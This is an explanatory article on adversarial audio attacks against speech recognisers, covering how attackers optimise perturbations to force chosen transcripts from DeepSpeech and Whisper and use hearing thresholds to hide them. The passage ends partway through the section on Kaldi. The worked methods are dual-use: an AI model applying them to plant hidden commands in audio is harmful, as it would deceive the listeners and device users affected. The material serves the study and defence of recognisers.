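# Inaudible adversarial examples in speech recognition

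## What does a speech recogniser receive, and what counts as an adversarial example?

A speech recogniser, also called an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, turns recorded speech into text. An adversarial example is a recording that someone has altered so that the recogniser transcribes something other than what the speaker said, while people who listen to it notice nothing unusual. Speech recognisers caption videos, take dictation, make recorded calls searchable and pass spoken commands to phones and household devices, so a wrong transcript can hide what a person said or set off an action that nobody asked for. By convention, x is the original recording, δ is the perturbation (the signal that the attacker adds), and x + δ is the altered recording.

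"Inaudible" has two meanings in this literature. Some attacks add a faint sound at ordinary frequencies and rely on the limits of human hearing to hide it. Others use ultrasound (sound above about 20 kHz), which humans cannot hear. The two kinds of attack differ in the form in which sound reaches the recogniser.

### One second of speech

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The usual rate for microphone speech is 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. Each sample is an integer between −32,768 and 32,767, so one second of speech is a list of 16,000 integers. A perturbation is another list of the same length as the recording, and the attacker adds each of its numbers to the corresponding sample.

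The highest frequency that a digital recording can represent, called the Nyquist frequency, is half its sampling rate. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* explains that this is because measuring a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the positive part and one for the negative. The Nyquist frequency is 8 kHz at 16,000 samples a second and 4 kHz for telephone speech, which has 8,000 samples a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a 9 kHz tone would produce the same samples as a 7 kHz tone, so converters filter out tones above the Nyquist frequency before sampling. Supplying a file with a higher sampling rate does not help an attacker avoid this limit. For example, OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), first resamples all audio to 16,000 Hz.

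Most people can hear 8 kHz, the highest frequency that a file sampled at 16 kHz can hold. It lies about an octave above the top note of a piano. A perturbation in such a file is therefore never too high-pitched for them to hear. If listeners miss it, it is either too faint or covered by louder speech, an effect called masking.

Such a file cannot contain ultrasound. Ultrasound can affect the recogniser only if something ahead of the converter shifts it to lower frequencies. Microphones do this because their response to strong ultrasound is slightly nonlinear. A listener and the recogniser receive the same signal when the attack is a faint perturbation, but only the recogniser misinterprets it. In an ultrasound attack they receive different signals, because the sound in the air is inaudible but the recorded file contains audible-band sound that a person could hear on playback.

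### From samples to features

Most recognisers first convert the samples into measurements of the sound's frequencies. They cut the recording into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds (400 samples) long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, which gives about 100 frames a second. A Fourier transform then computes how much energy each frame contains at each frequency.

A bank of filters then groups these energies into bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equally far apart to a listener. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to 1127 · ln(1 + f/700) mels. This spacing gives finer resolution at low frequencies than at high ones. If 80 bands divide the range up to 8 kHz evenly in mels, about 28 fall below 1,000 Hz and only about 4 between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. Finally, the recogniser takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because the ear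 also responds roughly logarithmically to sound level. This produces the log-mel spectrogram, a table of energy by time and frequency band. The original Whisper uses 80 bands, which reduces one second of speech from 16,000 samples to about 8,000 table entries.

Older systems also computed mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) by applying a second transform to the log spectrum. This transform separates the shape of the vocal tract, which determines the vowel or consonant, from the vibration of the vocal folds, which determines the pitch. Keeping the first 12 coefficients and an energy value gives 13 numbers per frame, and adding their first and second derivatives over time brings the total to 39.

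Both kinds of features discard some information that people use when they listen, so two recordings can sound quite different and still produce nearly the same table. This made the earliest attacks possible.

Some newer models skip the table. HuBERT, described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), learns its own features from raw samples through seven layers of small sliding filters. Its input is still 16 kHz audio, so the 8 kHz ceiling also applies.

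### From features to text

A neural network processes the features, and a decoder turns its output into text. Most recognisers use one of two output schemes, which give an attacker different things to manipulate.

In the first scheme, the network gives a probability for each character in every frame. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) used the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no character. There are far more frames than letters, so connectionist temporal classification (CTC) collapses the sequence of per-frame characters into text by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of the frame sequence a, a, b, blank, blank, b, which collapses to "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would have merged.

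Many frame sequences collapse to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. For example, if each of two frames has probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for the blank, the text "a" can arise as a-a, a-blank or blank-a, so its probability is 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.84. To find the best text for a whole recording, a decoder can take the most likely character in each frame and collapse the result (greedy decoding), or it can track many candidates at once (beam search). Hannun and colleagues also used a language model in the search, a table of how likely word sequences are, which changed the network's raw "bostin" to "boston". An attacker can't get more than one character from each frame. The version of DeepSpeech that Carlini and Wagner studied had 50 frames a second, so no perturbation could make it output more than 50 characters per second of audio.

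Whisper takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, or 3,000 frames, which an encoder condenses to 1,500 positions. A decoder then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the whole stretch of audio and all the tokens before it. The output starts with markers for the language and the task, transcription or translation, and a special marker indicates audio without speech. The decoder continues until it produces an end marker, as *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes. An early error therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens, and a perturbation that makes the end marker appear earlier cuts the transcript short. Neither effect has an exact counterpart in CTC.

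### Kinds of attack

C(x) is the text that a recogniser produces from a recording x, and δ is the perturbation that an attacker adds to the recording. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) differs at all from the correct text. A targeted attack succeeds if C(x + δ) equals a phrase t that the attacker has chosen. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks*, a 2018 explainer, illustrates the difference with the sentence "I'm taking a walk in Central Park". An untargeted attack might yield the harmless "I am taking a walk in Central Park", while a targeted one might yield "Call 911 immediately!".

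Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because a misspelt word does little for an adversary. *TransferBreaker* (2026) disagrees. Someone who wants speech to escape automatic moderation, keyword search or audit logs needs only an unusable transcript, not a particular wrong one. The disagreement is about degree, since one wrong letter and a transcript with most words wrong both count as untargeted success. A claim of untargeted success therefore means little without a measure of how much of the text was wrong. *TransferBreaker* also points out that a guarantee against every untargeted attack would rule out targeted ones too, because a recogniser that always returns the correct text never returns the attacker's.

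Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how each sample affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker who can submit recordings and read the transcripts can improve the attack by trial and error. In the threat model of *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker never interacts with the target while preparing the attack. The attacker derives the perturbation from a public substitute model and hopes it will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the target.

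Finally, attacks differ in how the audio is delivered to the model. A file-based attack feeds the altered samples directly to the model. An over-the-air attack plays them through a loudspeaker, and the room and microphone change them on the way. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers the related problem of recognising who is speaking, treats delivery as separate from knowledge and goal because it determines whether the attacker must allow for acoustic distortion. (That survey and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) call file-based attacks "over-the-line"; *TransferBreaker* calls them "digital".) Ultrasonic attacks must be over-the-air because they need a microphone to convert the signal. Faint perturbations can be delivered either way, but working as a file is no evidence that they will work through a loudspeaker.

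### Measuring the error and the noise

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the speaker said. "I'm taking a walk in Central Park" has seven words. If the recogniser returns "I am taking a walk in Central Park", it has substituted "I" for "I'm" and inserted "am", which makes two errors in seven words, or 29%. If it returns "Call 911 immediately", it has made three substitutions and four deletions, for a rate of 100%. Seven words of gibberish would also score 100%, and enough insertions can push the rate above 100%.

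The word error rate (WER) can therefore be 29% for a change that nobody would mind, and it does not distinguish noise from a dangerous command. When Radford and colleagues tested Whisper, they addressed the first problem by standardising spelling and formatting before counting errors, which lowered the WER by up to half on several datasets. Because of the second problem, studies of targeted attacks instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Carlini and Wagner count an attempt as successful only if the output matches the chosen phrase exactly. A WER under attack should also be compared with the WER without attack, which varies with the type of recording. Jurafsky and Martin list rates of about 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded from a distance.

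Decibels (dB) express the loudness of the perturbation as a ratio on a logarithmic scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 10 · log₁₀(power of the original / power of the perturbation), where power is the average of the squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the original. A perturbation with a tenth of the original's amplitude has a hundredth of its power, which gives an SNR of 20 dB, and one with a hundredth of the amplitude gives 40 dB.

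Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of δ with the largest sample of x and report the result as a negative number of decibels, so −40 dB is quieter than −20 dB. A click and a steady hiss can have the same peak but very different power, so this figure cannot be converted into one based on power when comparing papers. Neither figure is enough to tell whether people will hear the perturbation, because the ear is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others.

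### Hidden voice commands and Houdini

The first attacks to draw wide attention used audible sounds. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tested whether a device could recognise a command that people nearby could not understand. In their black-box version, they reduced a spoken command to MFCC features and rebuilt a sound from those features alone, which removed much of what listeners rely on and kept what the recogniser used. They played three commands to two smartphones in a conference room. The phones recognised 85% of the normal commands, and paid listeners understood 81%. For the distorted commands, the figures were 60% and 41%.

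Results for individual commands varied widely around the averages. For "OK Google", human understanding fell from 89% to 22% with no loss in machine recognition. For "Call 911", human understanding rose from 87% to 94%, even though the researchers had judged the distorted version unintelligible. They attributed this partly to priming, because a person who already knows the words is a poor judge of whether others can make them out. The same problem affects any claim of inaudibility based on the attackers' own listening.

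The white-box version of Carlini and colleagues' attack, against the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was much stronger. They used their knowledge of the model to build commands with very few frames for each speech sound, because people rely on duration to understand speech and Sphinx hardly did. Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 playings from a loudspeaker half a metre away. Only one of 377 human transcriptions captured its meaning, and when the researchers placed it between two ordinary sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. However, everyone could hear these commands as conspicuous noise, and they were not made by altering a harmless recording x.

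*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) added a small perturbation to real speech. An attacker would like to raise the word error rate (WER) directly, but the WER is a count and changes in jumps, so it has no gradient to follow. Houdini replaces it with a smooth substitute, the WER multiplied by a term for how narrowly the model scores one transcript above another. On 2,620 recordings of read speech, at the smallest perturbation tested, Houdini produced a WER 2.3 times as high as that from an attack using the network's ordinary CTC training loss.

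To check audibility, Cisse and colleagues played about 100 people an original and an altered clip, then one of the two again, and asked which it was. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They called this difference statistically insignificant. But with 100 clips and at least nine listeners for each, there were at least 900 judgements, and if these were independent, the result is slightly over two standard errors above chance. A few listeners may therefore have noticed a slight difference. The researchers also played altered clips to the Google Voice application on a telephone, and its transcripts were badly garbled. This was early evidence of transfer, but it rests on a handful of examples.

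Houdini fell short on targeted attacks. When the target phrase sounded like the original, the transcript moved towards it. For example, when the original was "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", the model returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded different, the transcript was wrong but did not become the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that speech recognisers were much harder to steer than the image systems they had attacked by the same method. A year later, Carlini and Wagner wrote that hidden-command attacks could produce a chosen phrase only by synthesising new audio, that Houdini could alter existing audio only towards similar-sounding phrases, and that nobody had yet altered an ordinary recording so that it was transcribed as an arbitrary sentence.

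## How is a perturbation found that yields a chosen transcription?

In their 2018 paper, Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations to ordinary recordings that made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech return whatever sentence they had chosen. The attack is white-box, meaning it requires access to the model's internals, and the altered audio is given to the model directly as a file rather than played through a speaker.

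An attacker finds the perturbation by gradient descent, which is also used to train speech recognisers. In training, as The Gradient explains, engineers keep the recordings fixed and adjust the model until the transcripts are correct, whereas the attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the recording until the model produces a particular wrong transcript. The gradient of a quantity with respect to a recording is a list of slopes, one per sample, each giving the rate at which the quantity changes when that sample changes slightly. Gradient descent changes every sample slightly in the direction that reduces the quantity, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

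### Replacing the exact match

The attacker wants the quietest δ that produces the target text t:

minimise dBₓ(δ) such that C(x + δ) = t

Here dBₓ(δ) is the level, in decibels, of the loudest sample of δ relative to the loudest sample of x. The samples of x + δ must also stay within the 16-bit range, which clipping ensures.

Gradient descent cannot solve this problem as it stands, because the condition C(x + δ) = t is either true or false. If the recogniser returns "good morning" and the target is "open the door", changing one sample by one unit almost always leaves the transcript unchanged. The slope is then zero and does not show which change would bring the transcript closer to the target. Cisse and colleagues had run into the same problem when they tried to raise the word error rate.

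Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition that the transcript equal t with a loss ℓ(x + δ, t), a number that falls smoothly as the target becomes more likely. Ideally, the loss would be zero or less exactly when the transcript equals t. Such a function is easy to write for an image classifier, which outputs one probability per label. It is harder to write for a speech network, because a decoder must still turn the output into text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They therefore used the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of t, which is also used to train such networks.

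The peak measure caused trouble of its own. Only the loudest sample determines the peak, so gradient descent pushes that sample down while others drift up, and the process tends to oscillate instead of settling. Carlini and Wagner turned the peak into a cap and penalised the total energy of the perturbation:

minimise |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) such that dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

The term |δ|² is the sum of the squared samples of δ, so every sample contributes to its gradient. The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the perturbation quiet. They started with a cap τ loose enough to make a solution easy to find. After each success, they lowered τ and continued from the current perturbation, until they could find no further solution. They computed the gradient from the loss back through the network and the MFCC features to the raw samples, and changed all the samples of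 a recording together. Each optimisation ran for at most 5,000 steps.

This procedure does not guarantee the quietest possible δ. Gradient descent can get stuck at a louder one, so the final loudness is only an upper limit on how loud a perturbation needs to be.

### Turning "cap" into "cat"

Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, explains the loss with the word "cat", which also works as a target for an attack. Suppose that a very short recording of the word "cap" fills four frames, and that the network gives these (invented) probabilities:

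| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The most likely characters are c, a, blank and p, which collapse to "cap". Seven four-frame sequences collapse to "cat". Three of them repeat a letter (such as c, a, a, t) and four contain one blank. Each sequence is called an alignment in CTC, and its probability is the product of its four entries. For c, a, blank, t this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.130. The other six alignments add 0.083, so "cat" has a probability of 0.213 and a CTC loss of −ln 0.213 = 1.55. The probability of "cap", calculated the same way, is 0.419.

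The loss changes even when a perturbation is too small to change the transcript. If a perturbation raises the probability of "t" in frame 4 from 0.30 to 0.31, the transcript is still "cap", but the loss falls from 1.55 to 1.51. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss in small steps. Once it has raised "t" to 0.5 and lowered "p" to 0.4, "cat" has a probability of 0.350 and "cap" has 0.282, so the recogniser returns "cat".

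At that point the loss is still 1.05. A CTC loss of zero would guarantee the target text, but the target appears long before the loss reaches zero, so an attack that keeps lowering the loss can add more sound than necessary.

Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun puts the number at almost 10⁴⁰ for 100 frames and 50 letters, and 100 frames is only two seconds of audio in DeepSpeech. Summing their probabilities still takes little computation because partial alignments that have produced the same letters by the same frame share the rest of the calculation. Dynamic programming adds up the probabilities of these partial alignments at each frame and carries forward only the total.

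### Leaving correct characters alone

In the example, raising the "c" in frame 1 from 0.9 to 1 would lower the loss further, from 1.05 to 0.95, and do nothing for a transcript that is already right. To avoid this waste, Carlini and Wagner designed another loss, which depends only on the margin by which a wanted character is losing. For a single frame it is:

max(highest probability of any other character − probability of the wanted character, 0)

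(The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which contradicts its own explanation.) For the alignment c, a, blank, t, this margin loss starts at zero in the first three frames. In frame 4 it starts at 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and reaches zero as soon as "t" overtakes "p". Further steps then minimise only |δ|², which makes the perturbation quieter.

The margin loss needs a target character for every frame, so the attacker has to choose one alignment, and trying them all would take far too long. Carlini and Wagner first ran the attack with the CTC loss and took the most likely character in each frame of the result as their alignment. They then ran it again with the margin loss, keeping that alignment fixed and starting from the perturbation they had already found. They also gave each frame its own constant c, because some characters are harder to force than others, and a single constant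 large enough for the hardest character would be larger than the rest need.

The margin loss ensures only that the target character ranks first in each frame, which is enough for greedy decoding but not always for beam search. Beam search combines the probabilities of alignments that produce the same text, so the most likely text can differ from the one given by the most likely single alignment. In a three-frame example from Hannun, the alignment b, b, b is more likely than either a, a, a or a, a, blank, so greedy decoding returns "b". But the other two alignments both produce "a", and together they are more likely than b, b, b. Similarly, a perturbation that makes each target character rank first by only a small margin can fail under beam search. Carlini and Wagner found that beam search often gave a text closer to the target than to the original, but not the exact target.

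### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test recordings in Mozilla's Common Voice collection. For each recording, they picked 10 incorrect transcriptions at random, excluding any that the recording was too short to produce. With the CTC loss, the attack produced the exact target in every case, at a mean distortion of −31 dB. At that level, if the speech peaks at 10,000 units, the perturbation peaks at 10,000 × 10^(−31/20), or about 280. The table converts their other results in the same way.

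| Task | Distortion | Peak of δ if the original peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any chosen sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB (mean) | about 280 |
| Any chosen sentence, margin loss, greedy decoding only | −38 dB (mean) | about 126 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB (mean) | about 1,260 |
| Music transcribed as a chosen sentence | −20 dB (mean) | about 1,000 |
| Speech transcribed as silence | below −45 dB | under 56 |

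The mean is −31 dB, but the 95% interval runs from −15 to −45 dB. For the same speech, that means perturbation peaks from about 1,780 units down to 56. The paper's abstract describes the altered audio as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. It does not explain the calculation, but the figure is consistent with the square of the peak ratio, since 0.028 squared is about 0.0008, or less than 0.1%.

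The margin loss more than halved the perturbation's amplitude without any change to the model. So the first figure of −31 dB partly reflected the limits of the attack, and a better attack might go below −38 dB.

Longer target transcriptions needed louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB for each extra character, or about 4 dB for 40 characters. Longer original recordings made the attack easier. The two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm this statistically.

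The test at 50 characters per second used the longest possible target, with one character for every frame. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces only about 15 characters a second, counting spaces. At the maximum rate only one alignment is possible, so the margin loss can be used without the preliminary run. The perturbation has to determine the output of every frame, and it was much louder than for shorter targets.

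When Carlini and Wagner started from five-second clips of classical music, the attack had to create every character from sounds that were not speech, and it needed 20,000 steps of gradient descent instead of 5,000.

Silence was the easiest target because they counted any run of spaces and blanks as silence, so the perturbation only had to make one of those two the most likely output in each frame. They think this partly explains why long recordings are easier to attack. A long recording has many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a subsequence that nearly spells the target, whereas with a short recording the attacker has to create new characters.

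Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on a single graphics card of the time to compute one perturbation, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once. This is too slow for altering live speech, but not for preparing a file in advance. They also found that the perturbations did not work when played through a loudspeaker, and that slight random noise could undo them.

### What the peak measure misses

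Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Most people can hear that noise once the talking stops, but the peak measure doesn't reflect this, because it compares the perturbation's peak with the recording's peak, wherever each occurs. Suppose the speech peaks at 10,000 units, the background in the pauses peaks at 300, and the perturbation reaches 280 throughout. The reported distortion is −31 dB, but in the pauses the perturbation is nearly as loud as the background.

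Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, had 18 people judge altered recordings of short spoken commands, and concluded that the customary measures do not reliably predict what people notice. Their page of sound samples, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, includes a perturbation at −40 dB by the customary measure but −19 dB in the background part of the recording. For another, the figures are −35 dB and −8 dB. These were universal perturbations, which have to work on many recordings and so tend to be louder. When Vadillo and Santana first tried perturbations made for individual recordings, they judged the results imperceptible. But their model only had to choose among twelve categories, and such a model is much easier to fool than one that transcribes full sentences.

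*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could hear the perturbations made by Carlini and Wagner's method, although on a different recogniser. Online listeners wearing headphones were asked whether they heard any background noise in each clip. They reported noise in 66% of the altered clips and in 19% of the untouched recordings. When they heard an original and its altered version, they called the two identical 24% of the time, compared with 85% when both clips were the same. Most of these perturbations were therefore faint but audible.

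Absolute level also affects how perceptible a perturbation is. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, calls a peak of 500 units "fairly perceptible". For speech that peaks at 10,000 units, 500 is −26 dB, well inside the range that Carlini and Wagner reported.

### Why a single step fails

Thousands of steps are expensive, and on images a single one is often enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and changes every input value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. For a targeted attack on speech this gives:

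x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of ℓ(x, t))

The method follows from a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Consider a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε · m · n. The effects of small changes therefore add up to more as the input gets longer. One second of speech has 16,000 samples, so with weights of size 0.001 and a change of 10 units per sample, the sum moves by 160. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by a little over 1. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to happen in them too. They listed the LSTM (long short-term memory), a unit that carries information from one time step to the next, among the components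 designed to behave in very linear ways.

DeepSpeech contains LSTMs, yet the single step failed to produce a chosen transcript. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. One led towards an adversarial example they had already found by many small steps, and the other followed the sign of the gradient. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the gradient line, as expected, but it then levelled off and never dropped below 10, the level needed for the transcript to match the target. The loss along the line towards the known adversarial example eventually did.

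So there was a straight path to the target, but the gradient at the start did not point along it. A gradient gives the slopes only at the point where it is computed, and the slopes changed further out. Carlini and Wagner attribute this change to the MFCC computation, which includes a logarithm, and to the many rounds of LSTM processing. The LSTM processes a ten-second recording as 500 frames in sequence, so even mild nonlinearity can compound.

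Their experiment shows that a single linear approximation, made at the original recording, does not extend as far as a targeted adversarial example. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that linearity does not hold for audio. The single step did work for untargeted attacks, although repeated steps needed less distortion, and the linear account mainly explains how small changes can upset a model's output. Producing one exact sentence is harder, because every character has to come out right at once. Images and speech therefore differed in the difficulty of the task as well as in the type of input. The iterative attack also depends on the model being roughly linear over each small step, because otherwise its gradients would be useless.

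The linear explanation has been challenged on images too. Many image networks divide their inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its single-step adversarial version were not in the same region, and that the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. That is too strong if the slopes on either side of a boundary are nearly the same, since a curve made of many short straight segments can still be almost straight overall. The finding does show that exact linearity cannot be why the single step works on images.

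### Models that write one token at a time

Newer recognisers have long superseded DeepSpeech, so its 100% is a historical result. For those that write token by token, such as Whisper, the optimisation carries over with a different loss:

ℓ(x + δ, t) = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ given t₁) + log P(t₃ given t₁, t₂) + …]

The cross-entropy loss, which engineers also use to train these models, is the negative natural logarithm of the target transcription's probability. The decoder writes the target as one sequence of tokens, so this probability is the product of the token probabilities, with no alignments to add up. Each token's probability depends on the altered audio and the tokens before it. If each letter of "cat" were a token, with probabilities of 0.9 for "c", 0.8 for "a" after "c" and 0.3 for "t" after "ca", the word would have a probability of 0.216 and a loss of 1.53. The end marker counts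 as one more token, because the model must also stop in the right place.

Qin and colleagues used this loss against Lingvo, a recogniser whose decoder attends to different parts of the audio as it writes text. In the first stage of their attack, they repeatedly changed every sample by a fixed amount according to the sign of its slope, then clipped δ to a cap. They gradually lowered the cap, as Carlini and Wagner had done. Each update is a small fast gradient sign step with a freshly computed gradient, so using only the sign cannot explain why the single step fails. For comparison, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings of read speech, and that attack reached the target every time. They chose targets about as long as the original sentences because they considered it unrealistic to turn a short clip into a much longer text.

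To attack Whisper, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, minimised the cross-entropy loss plus c · |δ|² while capping the perturbation's peak amplitude. Here c multiplies the size of the perturbation, not the loss, so a larger c means a quieter result. The cap began at a tenth of full scale. Each time Whisper returned the target, they multiplied the cap by 0.7, lowering it by about 3 dB, up to eight times. An attack on the medium-sized model took up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

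At first this had trouble fooling Whisper, and Olivier and Raj traced the problem to the first token, which was unusually hard to push towards the target. A likely reason is that the later tokens get help from the text before them. Their target was "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and once a model has written "OK", the word "Google" is plausible whatever the audio contains. The first word has no such support. It also matters more than the loss suggests, because the loss computes each token's probability as if all the earlier ones were already correct, whereas a running model continues from whatever it has actually written. Olivier and Raj counted the first token twice in the average:

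ℓ = (2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L) / (L + 1)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss for token i and L is the number of tokens in the target. With this change, the attack made every size of Whisper tested output the sentence, though not for every recording.

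## How is the perturbation hidden from human listeners?

Listeners could hear most of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations because the attack controlled only how loud the added sound was. Whether a person hears a faint sound also depends on its frequency and on what else is playing. Later attacks use the models of hearing from MP3 compression to put the added sound where people are least likely to notice it. These perturbations are still in the audible band, not in ultrasound.

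### Three limits of hearing

The threshold in quiet is the level at which a person with normal hearing can just detect a pure tone in silence. Qin and colleagues use a standard approximation, where F is the frequency in kilohertz:

threshold in quiet = 3.64 · F^(−0.8) − 6.5 · e^(−0.6(F − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · F⁴

The formula gives the hearing threshold in decibels of sound pressure, where 0 dB is roughly the faintest 1 kHz tone a young adult can hear. The threshold is 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB at 3.3 kHz (near the frequency where hearing is keenest), 5 dB at 8 kHz and 66 dB at 16 kHz. The steep rise above 8 kHz doesn't help an attacker who alters a file sampled at 16 kHz, because such a file contains no frequencies above 8 kHz. Between 500 Hz and 8 kHz the threshold stays below 7 dB, so in silence people would hear almost anything added there.

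A perturbation is much easier to hide under a louder sound. In frequency masking, one sound (the masker) makes a quieter sound at a nearby frequency inaudible. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021) gives the example of crickets that nobody hears while the television is on. Psychoacousticians measure the distance between frequencies in Barks, a unit based on how the inner ear divides up frequencies. One Bark is the width of one critical band, and 24 of these bands cover the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz. A masker hides sounds above its own frequency better than sounds below it.

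A loud sound also hides quieter ones for roughly 20 milliseconds before it starts and 100 milliseconds or more after it ends. *Dompteur* (2021), which builds a defence on the limits of hearing, describes this effect, called temporal masking. Attackers have relied mainly on frequency masking. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), for instance, mentions both kinds but uses only frequency masking to hide its perturbations.

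### A masking threshold for one frame

An MP3 encoder saves space by storing parts of a sound inaccurately, and it uses a masking threshold to keep the resulting errors inaudible. An attacker can hide the perturbation δ by keeping it below the same threshold.

Qin and colleagues cut the recording into overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and compute the level at 1,025 frequencies about 8 Hz apart. They then shift all the levels so that the loudest is 96 dB. Suppose that a frame contains only a steady tone at 1,000 Hz, which is therefore at 96 dB. The calculation has four steps:

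1. Find the maskers. A masker must be at least as loud as the frequencies on either side of it, above the threshold in quiet, and the loudest component within half a Bark. The tone qualifies. (Qin and colleagues also add the energy of the two neighbouring frequencies to each masker, which this example leaves out.)
2. Find the threshold at the masker's own frequency. This is the masker's level minus 6.025 + 0.275b, where b is its position in Bark. The tone is at 8.5 Bark, so the threshold is 96 − 8.4, or about 88 dB.
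3. Extend the threshold to other frequencies. Towards lower frequencies it falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher ones it falls more slowly if the masker is loud, by 27 − 0.37 · (96 − 40) = 6.3 dB per Bark for this tone.
4. Combine the thresholds of all maskers with the threshold in quiet by converting them to powers, adding them and converting back to decibels. Two maskers that each give 50 dB at some frequency together give 53 dB.

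| Frequency | Position (Bark) | Threshold in quiet (dB) | Threshold from the tone (dB) | Combined (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 4.7 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 800 Hz | 7.1 | 4 | 51 | 51 |
| 1,000 Hz | 8.5 | 3 | 88 | 88 |
| 1,500 Hz | 11.2 | 2 | 71 | 71 |
| 2,000 Hz | 13.1 | 0 | 59 | 59 |
| 4,000 Hz | 17.3 | −3 | 33 | 33 |

A second tone 31 dB quieter than the first, matching the average distortion in Carlini and Wagner's main experiment, would have a level of 65 dB. At 1,500 Hz it would be 6 dB below the threshold, and the model predicts that nobody would hear it. At 800 Hz it would be 14 dB above the threshold and should be plainly audible, although the peak measure is −31 dB in both cases.

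The prediction also depends on playback volume. The formulas set the loudest component at 96 dB, about as loud as a lawnmower. If the listener turns the clip down by 30 dB, to the level of conversation, the masking tone no longer hides sounds as far above it in frequency. Its masking threshold at 1,500 Hz drops from 71 to 11 dB, while the added tone drops only from 65 to 35 dB. By the same formulas, the added tone was hidden at the original volume but is now 24 dB above the threshold.

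Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone. Noise-like maskers hide more than tones do, so this simplification makes the thresholds stricter and the perturbation harder to hear. The long frame can make the perturbation easier to hear. A frame that contains the end of a pause and the start of a word gets a single threshold, so some of the energy allowed for the word can end up in the pause, too early for temporal masking to hide it.

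### Limiting each step of the attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) applied MP3's hearing thresholds to an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Kaldi's neural network estimates which fragment of a speech sound each frame contains, and a separate decoder searches for the most likely sequence of words. The attack was white-box, and the researchers fed the altered files directly to the recogniser.

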